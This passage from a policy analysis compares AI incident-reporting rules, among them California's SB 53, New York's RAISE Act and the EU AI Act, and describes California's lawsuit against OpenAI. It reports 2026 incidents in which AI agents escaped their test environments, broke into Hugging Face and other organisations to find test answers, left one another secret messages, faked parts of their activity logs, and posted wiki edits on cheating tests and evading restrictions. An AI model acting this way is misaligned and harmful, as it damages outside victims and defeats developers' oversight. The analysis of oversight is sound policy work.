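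The agencies offer no legal protection in return, and voluntary guidance could not bind a court anyway. The guidance also doesn't mention privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably. They advise companies to have a lawyer direct their investigations where appropriate, which may protect the company but is unlikely to make its reports franker. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information might protect part of a report, but an account of why a developer's own agent ignored its limits is mostly not about an outside attacker.

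Who receives the reports could also make developers cautious. Pilots report to NASA because it cannot suspend their licences. Jay Clayton oversees the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, and also heads the White House task force on AI. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies, sits on the same task force. A developer that gives the NSA a frank report of a near miss has no assurance that the report won't reach people who might penalize the developer.

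Developers don't yet know what they will learn from one another's reports. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to set up a group where organisations can share lessons from incidents, and to examine what information AI incident reports should contain, but that its road map has no deadlines.

### The incidents and their dates

Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities in a closed environment, with some safeguards disabled, when agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to the police. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July, told Hugging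 Face on 20 July and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

Monitoring tools had already alerted OpenAI's staff on 27 June and 5 July. After the first alert, the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. After the second, the company made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before agents reached the public internet again. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Under the October definitions, these events would have counted at least as near misses, but a channel for reporting near misses would have helped only if somebody had recognised them as such. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communications at the time.

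The disclosure prompted others. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. Anthropic had reviewed about 141,000 test runs by then, and the earliest incident dated from April, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Two of the organisations had not noticed the break-ins. Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August, and Google confirmed three on 18 September. These cases arose in tests run by Irregular, an outside testing company, where a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet.

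The incidents also affected governments. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending obtained non-public files from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, although OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. In July an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Another was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form but submitted 20 incomplete applications to the real State Department website, none of which the department processed.

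The table gives the known dates in 2026. Those for Medicare are in Australian time.

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Told those affected | Became public | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, German wiki | From May | Weeks before September | Not known | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
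| OpenAI, Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | By late July | Not known | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta, one company | Not known | Late July | Not known | By 5 August | The Information |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | Date not known | By 18 September | *Wall Street Journal* |
| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | Late September | 5–9 October | 9 October | Philadelphia police and Anthropic |
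| Anthropic, visa forms | May and August | Late September | By 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic |

### Slow to notice or slow to tell

TechRadar's contributor lists delays of 72 days for the police tip, 84 days for Medicare and roughly four months for Google. The dates in the table broadly support these figures, but the figures measure different things.

Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip, counting from 18 July to 28 September, which matches the company's account that it found the incident in late September. It then told the police within about a week and a half. In The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the police call the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, but nearly all of the delay was in detecting the incident.

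Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the Medicare breach on 18 June to OpenAI's report of it on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails later tabled in the Australian parliament to date the breach to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's email to the early morning of 10 September. The more exact count is therefore 83 days. The extra day is probably because it was still 18 June in America when the breach happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, so at most 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew, and at least 29 passed afterwards. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

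The four months in Google's case run from the breaches in May to its public confirmation. Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, so Google knew for about seven weeks before it confirmed the breaches publicly. Google says it made sure that the three victims were aware, but doesn't say when. The four-month figure therefore shows that Google was slow to tell the public, but not how long the victims waited to be told.

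A reporting deadline could have shortened OpenAI's 29-day delay, but it would have done little about the 72 days in which Anthropic didn't know that its model had written to the police. Better monitoring and regular searches of old test records would help companies notice incidents sooner. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs.

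A victim warned late may also lose its own evidence. TechRadar's contributor notes that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. If Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had kept its logs for only that long, it would have had a week after OpenAI's email to save the record of the breach.

The Australian government also lost time. OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and opened the email about 36 hours after OpenAI sent it. They took until 15 September to confirm the fault, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reasonably criticised OpenAI for choosing that inbox, but a developer that wants to warn a foreign government quickly needs a known address with somebody on duty.

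OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September, along with six cases that did not include the Medicare incident. For security reasons, it puts cases that affect outsiders on what it calls its "Slow Track", though it aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Holding back details until a victim has repaired its systems is sensible, but the framework lets OpenAI decide how long to wait in the cases where the public has the strongest interest.

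### Who revealed the incidents

Outsiders gave the first public account in five of the eight cases in the table. Anthropic did so in two, and in the police case the department and the company disclosed the incident on the same day. The table covers the best-known incidents, not a representative sample. Developers disclosed many lesser ones themselves, so the share of all cases that outsiders revealed first is probably lower.

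The first party to make an incident public may also not be the one that discovered it. Albanese announced the Medicare breach, but his government knew about it only because OpenAI had sent the email. He said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The journalists who broke the Google and Meta stories reported incidents the companies already knew about. Without a developer's review of its own records, some victims would probably never have learned that an AI agent had been in their systems.

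The wiki case is the strongest evidence against voluntary reporting. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, searched the open internet for signs of unauthorised agents and in late August found more than 15,000 edits, many of which described ways to cheat on tests and avoid OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks, according to NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carries the Reuters report. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the day after the story appeared and said its disclosure practices needed to expand.

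Outsiders can detect an AI agent's misbehaviour only when it leaves traces in public, so they miss anything that stays entirely within a developer's network. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, an AI research organisation, also noticed a failed attempt to attack the US Department of Education's website, apparently by agents linked to OpenAI.

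Google gave a different reason for staying quiet, saying it did not need to announce its case because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Each time, the model had stopped by itself after getting into a real company's systems. An account of why it stopped might have been very useful to engineers elsewhere, especially as Anthropic's models had carried on in similar circumstances. When developers choose what to report, they may leave out partial successes as well as embarrassing failures.

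### Why developers disclosed at all

The self-reporting model used earlier seems to predict that developers will not report incidents when they face no fine for concealing them and their reports are not kept confidential.

The prediction changes if being caught hiding an incident is worse for a developer than disclosing it. If being caught is three times as bad, the developer does better to disclose whenever the chance that someone else will expose the incident is above one in three, even without a fine. After 21 July, the chance may well have passed that level for incidents that affected outsiders. Hugging Face had shown that a victim could detect an AI attack, Irregular knew about several companies' cases, and journalists were asking questions. The timing fits, since the main disclosures came after OpenAI's, even though some of the incidents dated from April and May.

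Another explanation is that developers didn't know about the incidents until OpenAI's case prompted them to look. To find out, members of Congress asked Anthropic, in a letter published by the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, whether it learned of its incidents only through the review it began after OpenAI's disclosure. In a follow-up, Casar's office said that Anthropic had left another question unanswered, and asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July. A company with no duty to answer can disclose an incident in detail and still omit the information that would show whether it should have acted sooner.

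On either explanation, near misses inside a company are the least likely to become public, because developers have little fear of exposure. The October practices give these events a name and provide somewhere to report them, but they don't increase that fear.

### Confidentiality and protection from lawsuits

Developers that disclosed incidents in 2026 faced legal trouble afterwards. After OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack, 15 states demanded that it preserve evidence, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating by early September. Australia's government set up a task force to examine, among other things, whether the Medicare breach was a crime. Each response is easy to defend, since an outsider had suffered an intrusion, but such responses may discourage the next company that finds an incident in its old test records from disclosing it.

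Companies may avoid looking for incidents. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to examine a broader pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Whichever account is right, a duty that begins when a company becomes aware of an incident gives a reluctant company a reason not to find out, and so does a voluntary system in which everything it finds can be used against it.

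A safe harbour for reporters could reduce that fear. Removing a frontier developer's name from a report would rarely hide its identity, so the law could instead limit how others use the report. For example, it might prevent agencies from basing a penalty on a voluntary near-miss report and keep the company's analysis of what went wrong out of civil lawsuits, while leaving the underlying logs available as evidence. The protection would probably have to come from Congress, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue and a promise by NIST would not bind them.

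Such protection should probably not apply when someone outside the company has been harmed. If it covered the whole of the Hugging Face incident, it could deny the victim an explanation and perhaps compensation. The immunity that aviation rules give pilots similarly excludes accidents and crimes. The case for protecting reports of near misses is much stronger, because nobody loses a claim and there would usually be no information without a report. Hoefer notes that GovAI has also recommended including near misses in reporting regimes and encouraging candid, early reports.

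### The White House's demand

On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report on the police tip and other incidents, the White House appeared to end the voluntary period. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. The Super Intelligence Force, Clayton's task force, called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step.

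The task force did not say how it would check compliance or what would happen to a company that refused, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. When Trump announced the group, he did not specify its authority either (El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*). The Biden administration had been more explicit about its authority. When the Commerce Department began requiring some developers to report safety test results in January 2024, it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over the economy (Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024)). Industry groups objected to this requirement. Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025.

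The administration's next steps suggest that it did not regard the matter as settled. In mid-October the task force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to design a process for companies to report breaches and other incidents. The next day NIST and its partners published practices they called voluntary. The day after that, Clayton said the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, which it would have had less reason to do if the demand of 9 October had already created a binding duty.

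A company might obey anyway, because the federal government buys AI products and can put pressure on a developer in other ways. Few executives would want to explain to the president why they had hidden an attack on a federal website. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that, according to Clayton, the administration immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and patch their systems. It also reports that the task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, and said the government would not simply wait for companies to report on their own work.

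For now, the demand works as a regulatory threat. It did not prompt Anthropic's disclosures, which the company made before officials announced the demand. The task force's recommendations are due in early February 2027. If they don't include a duty to report, developers will have less reason to treat the demand as mandatory.

### Employees as a channel

Employees often know about an incident long before anyone outside the company, and they may want to report what their managers would keep quiet. Some did so in 2026 by leaking information to Reuters. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in by its models after a researcher had resigned over safety concerns, but the resignation may not have caused the disclosure.

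A company can use contracts to stop employees from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the restriction existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company said it would not enforce the terms.

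OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff to raise good-faith concerns about AI safety when ordinary discussion has not resolved them. Its definition of retaliation includes subtle forms, such as isolating someone who has complained, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Every employer needs some such exception, but employees and managers will disagree about whether a bad review is honest feedback or retaliation. Under an internal policy, the company judges these disputes, at least at first.

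California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Their employer can't withdraw this protection. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. SB 53 does not protect people who go to the press, which was the route that worked in the wiki case.

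The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would reach further, covering employees and contractors throughout the country. Workers who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement, double back pay and damages, and employers could not use a contract to remove those rights. The bill as introduced covers reports of violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

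An OpenAI employee who saw the agents' messages on the German wiki in June could not have been sure of meeting that last test, because nobody had been hurt and the danger was hard to specify. If the bill included the October definition of a control near miss, the employee would not have to judge how dangerous the event was before deciding whether it was safe to report it.

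## What have mandatory duties on frontier developers achieved so far?

California's SB 53 has turned some voluntary practices into duties, mainly the publication of safety plans. The law had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The most complete count of OpenAI's incidents came from an investigation by California's Attorney General, who then sued the company under much older laws.

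### Four laws compared

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI safety, and the European Union regulates the most capable general-purpose models through its AI Act. The table sets out their main terms. The New York terms come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the audit date for Illinois comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers can sign the code of practice in the last column to show that they comply with the AI Act.

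| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, and of smaller models that the EU designates |
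| What they must publish | A frontier AI framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework | A safety framework | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Reports required | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
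| Largest fine, and enforcer | $1 million per violation; state Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation; state Attorney General | – | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; European Commission |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

(The dash leaves that entry open. It doesn't mean that Illinois has no penalties.)

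The American laws concentrate on extreme events. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The EU regime also covers disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and harms than any state law.

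### What the laws added to existing practice

Most of what SB 53 requires developers to publish was already normal at the largest companies. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported enough. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said in a California State Senate press release that it "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". When the governor signed it, Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, praised the absence of "prescriptive technical mandates" and OpenAI gave it qualified support, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

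By then, legislators had made the bill easier to accept. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also dropped a requirement that developers publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally.

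CSIS finds the same pattern in other states, where modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed. SB 1047, California's failed 2024 bill, would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits and to be able to shut a model down. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also required audits, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

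Codifying a practice can still be useful, since a developer that already publishes a framework gains some assurance that its rivals must do so too. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can also face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, or for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

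The duty to explain changes may not apply to the separate safety policies in which OpenAI and Anthropic make their more ambitious promises. For example, Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause may not count as a change to the framework the law requires.

SB 53 also gave the state some information that developers had not routinely shared. Large frontier developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, and OES must keep the summaries confidential. This duty matters because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it.

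The other laws go further than SB 53 in some ways. New York's deadline for reporting safety incidents is 72 hours, compared with California's ordinary deadline of 15 days. Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits. The EU requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to describe how they do so and then do what they described.

### What developers have published and reported

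The clearest result so far is the publication of safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic now have frameworks written to comply with SB 53, but both had published safety policies for years before it, so the law has done more to change the legal status of these documents than to bring them about.

Incident reporting under SB 53 is much harder to judge, because reports to OES are exempt from California's public records law. OES must publish anonymised annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, but only from 1 January 2027. Confidentiality may make the reports franker, but until the summaries begin, outsiders can't tell whether developers had no incidents to report or ignored the duty.

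Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and that the company disputed this. The public accusation came within six weeks of the law taking effect, and it shows that outsiders can use the law to challenge a particular release. But the group couldn't take the claim to court under SB 53 itself, because only the Attorney General can seek the law's penalties.

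### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The main reason is the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers death or injury caused by theft of model weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

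The definition also includes a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The incident comes closer to meeting this part of the definition. Mission Local reports that an investigation by the research organisation METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so the exclusion doesn't obviously apply.

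However, the deception must also demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test. A regulator could reply that hundreds of agents deceiving their developer and coordinating an attack make a much worse incident more likely. The wording partly supports both readings, and a developer deciding whether it must report has a strong incentive to choose the one that doesn't require a report.

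The narrow definition was partly deliberate. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reported when the bill passed that legislators had weakened a provision on hacking so that it applied only where there was physical harm. The New York bill, as it then stood, would have required reports even when serious harm was only possible. An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is reasonable, since AI companies suffer ordinary cyberattacks like everyone else, but it doesn't explain why the state shouldn't get a report when a company's own agents carry out the attack.

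Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. His view needs some discounting because he wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he said this. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna argued that regulation belongs at the federal level. OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047, but after the attack its leaders called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

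Other American laws left a similar gap. CNA explained in September 2026 that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and that every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour during testing may not have to report it under either rule.

The EU's rules led OpenAI to notify authorities of this incident, while California's did not. The difference is probably that the EU's code of practice treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody is injured. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge European enforcement from its record.

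### GovAI's proposals for reporting

A report to an authority doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from the failure. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara published on 18 September 2026, points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation of an incident or make developers routinely share its lessons with the rest of the industry. The brief also notes that the public learned of the summer's incidents only through independent research and public disclosures, although several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting. GovAI makes seven recommendations:

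1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an AI agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
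7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

A duty to report near misses would have changed the result in California the most, because incidents would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 already covers some incidents during internal use, and OES's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved such use. Extending the law to training and testing would therefore help little if reports still depended on death, injury or a demonstrated risk of catastrophe.

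Near misses are also the easiest incidents to conceal, a problem that GovAI's other proposals partly address. If developers must keep their logs, an investigator can later check whether they concealed something. Better tracing would help victims such as Hugging Face, which published its account of the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. The proposed safe harbour would reduce the legal risk to a developer of reporting honestly. It is an enabling measure within a compelling regime, a combination that American aviation already uses.

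Developers would probably resist the independent investigations most. A developer can write a short incident report without revealing much, but an investigator may ask what managers knew and why they let a test continue. METR's investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company had responded. A legal duty could prevent a developer from setting that condition.

### California's suit against OpenAI

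On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

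The suit makes two claims. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

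The state's investigation has already produced evidence about voluntary disclosure. Investigators served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the complaint's figures. OpenAI told the state that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but it had made only 27 of these cases public.

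OpenAI reported these 80 cases itself, and not all of them are confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have been waiting to publish others until the victims had repaired their systems. Even so, legal pressure seems to have led the company to disclose many incidents it had not chosen to publish.

OpenAI may not have disclosed every incident it knows about. California's complaint accuses it of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). A power to demand records is less useful when investigators know much less than the company about which records exist. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that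 the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major developer had identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

Four days earlier, four non-profit organisations had prepared a suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, seeks court orders instead of damages. Private groups can't seek SB 53's penalties, but they can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property. An organisation that no AI agent attacked may find it hard to show such a loss.

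The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted each misled customer separately, 100,000 customers would bring the total to $500 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A court order changing how the company tests its models could matter more than any of these payments, because it would directly address the conduct that caused the attack.

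The court has not yet ruled on the claims. Winning them could take years, and a judge would have to decide what adequate AI testing looks like without a detailed statute for guidance. General laws let California act after SB 53's reporting duty failed to apply, but they are a slow way to set safety standards. They may also discourage disclosure. The claim that OpenAI misled the public depends on what the company said about its testing, so a developer that had promised less would have been harder to sue on that ground. SB 53 reduces the advantage of saying less because it requires developers to publish a framework, so they can't avoid the risk of a false statement by staying silent.

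### Objections to mandatory duties

Critics of frontier AI laws often point to vague terms, understaffed regulators and fines that are too large or too small. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush* (2025), the law professor Peter Salib answers that these complaints "would apply to literally any law". He thinks they justify rejecting a bill only if the critic can describe a better one and has reason to expect Congress to pass it. Salib was defending SB 1047 and an early version of the RAISE Act, both more demanding than SB 53. His argument is a good reply to people who would rather wait, but legislators still need to know which weaknesses in the enacted laws they can fix.

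A developer may comply with these duties while changing little about its practices. SB 53 requires its framework to cover ten topics, from cybersecurity to the use of outside evaluators, and a well-staffed legal department can write this without delaying any releases. The best reply is that the framework is enforceable. Once a company has written that it will run a test before releasing a model, skipping the test becomes a violation. But somebody has to notice the violation, and California does not require an outside auditor. The dispute over OpenAI's coding model began because a watchdog compared a public release with public documents, which it could not have done for a model used only inside the company.

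SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because it holds them to standards they write themselves. A developer that promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to catch breaking that promise, while one that promises to stop at a defined danger level may be liable for a mistake. Most frameworks were already vague before the law took effect. The usual argument for letting companies write their own standards is that they know more than officials, and Salib adds that they can choose the precautions that interfere least with innovation. These are good reasons to let a company choose its methods, but weaker reasons to let it decide how much danger the public should accept. Legislators could set a minimum standard of care and still leave the methods to the company.

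*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. Governments that act too early may lock in bad policies, and those that wait may leave the public unprotected. Under the approach the report describes, the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify what the developers say. So far California relies much more on trust than on verification, and the report admits that the state still needs better evaluators and more information about serious incidents.

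The fines are tiny for the companies that matter most. California's $1 million cap is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales, and a developer with $20 billion earns that much in about 26 minutes. The EU could fine the larger company up to $600 million. Salib regards caps as a way to avoid ruining companies, which is sensible, but California could raise its cap a hundredfold without ruining a company of that size. A small fine can still have some effect, because a lawsuit brings bad publicity and may force managers to give evidence, but it is unlikely to persuade a developer to report an incident that could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in lost business.

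Regulators may also lack the people to check what developers tell them. OES is an emergency management agency, and it has to compete for AI experts with the companies that report to it. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined OES, but another has gone to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI. Salib rightly replies that every regulator has limited resources, but there are so few frontier developers that a few dozen capable specialists could examine all of them. The state would have to pay those specialists well and give them more informative material than the developers' summaries.

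SB 53 deals fairly well with the worry that safety rules keep small companies out of the market. Its heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and very few start-ups will reach even the computing threshold above which smaller developers must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. The greater risk is that the law regulates small companies too lightly. The Legislature warned that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a small company with a dangerous model would not currently face them for failing to report an incident. The EU can bring such a model under its stricter rules by designating it.

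Forced disclosure also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court gave states some freedom to require factual and uncontroversial information in advertising. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that parts of a California social media law were probably unconstitutional. The law made companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, which the court thought compelled them to express opinions on controversial subjects.

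On that reasoning, the date and description of an AI incident should be relatively safe to require, since they are facts. A company's explanation of how it judges catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion. SB 53 reduces the danger by letting developers write their own frameworks in their own words and redact trade secrets and sensitive security information before publishing. Redaction should help against complaints like xAI's about a separate California law on training data, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). It is less effective against a free-speech claim, because a company can object to having to speak at all.

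Legislators chose disclosure partly because it seemed less burdensome than telling developers how to build and test their models. But requiring a company to secure its weights or isolate its tests from the internet may be less open to a free-speech challenge than requiring it to write about those measures, because the first kind of rule mainly regulates conduct.

### Broad principles before detailed rules

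Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend that governments begin with broad principles for safe development. They say regulators should closely oversee how developers apply these principles and urgently build their own expertise, and then add more specific rules as they learn what works. Salib similarly says that flexible standards have some advantages while nobody yet knows the best precautions.

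California's experience supports this order, at least for incident reporting. Legislators wrote a specific list of reportable events in 2025, and by the following summer it had failed to cover the most important AI incident to date. A broader duty to report any serious failure of a developer's control over its models would have covered the attack, and probably the messages on the German wiki too.

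Under a broad duty, developers and officials will disagree about what counts as serious. The developer decides first, usually in private, and will tend to decide in its own favour. A broad duty therefore needs a stronger regulator than detailed rules do, one that publishes examples, answers questions quickly and challenges companies that report too little. If California adopted a broad duty without such a regulator, it would have a better definition but would not get better information.

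Detailed rules also need a reliable way to be updated. SB 53's annual review is narrower than the governor's office suggested when it told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department's instructions do not mention the definition of a critical safety incident, the one that failed in July.

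OES can also adapt the duty without waiting for a new law, by designating a federal law, or even a guidance document, whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard instead, and if it does, breaking that standard violates SB 53. If the federal practices of October 2026 qualified, their voluntary guidance on control incidents and near misses could become binding on a developer that chose to follow them. But a developer that can comply with California's rules by reporting almost nothing has little reason to choose a broader duty.

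## Do outside evaluators get better access by invitation or by law?

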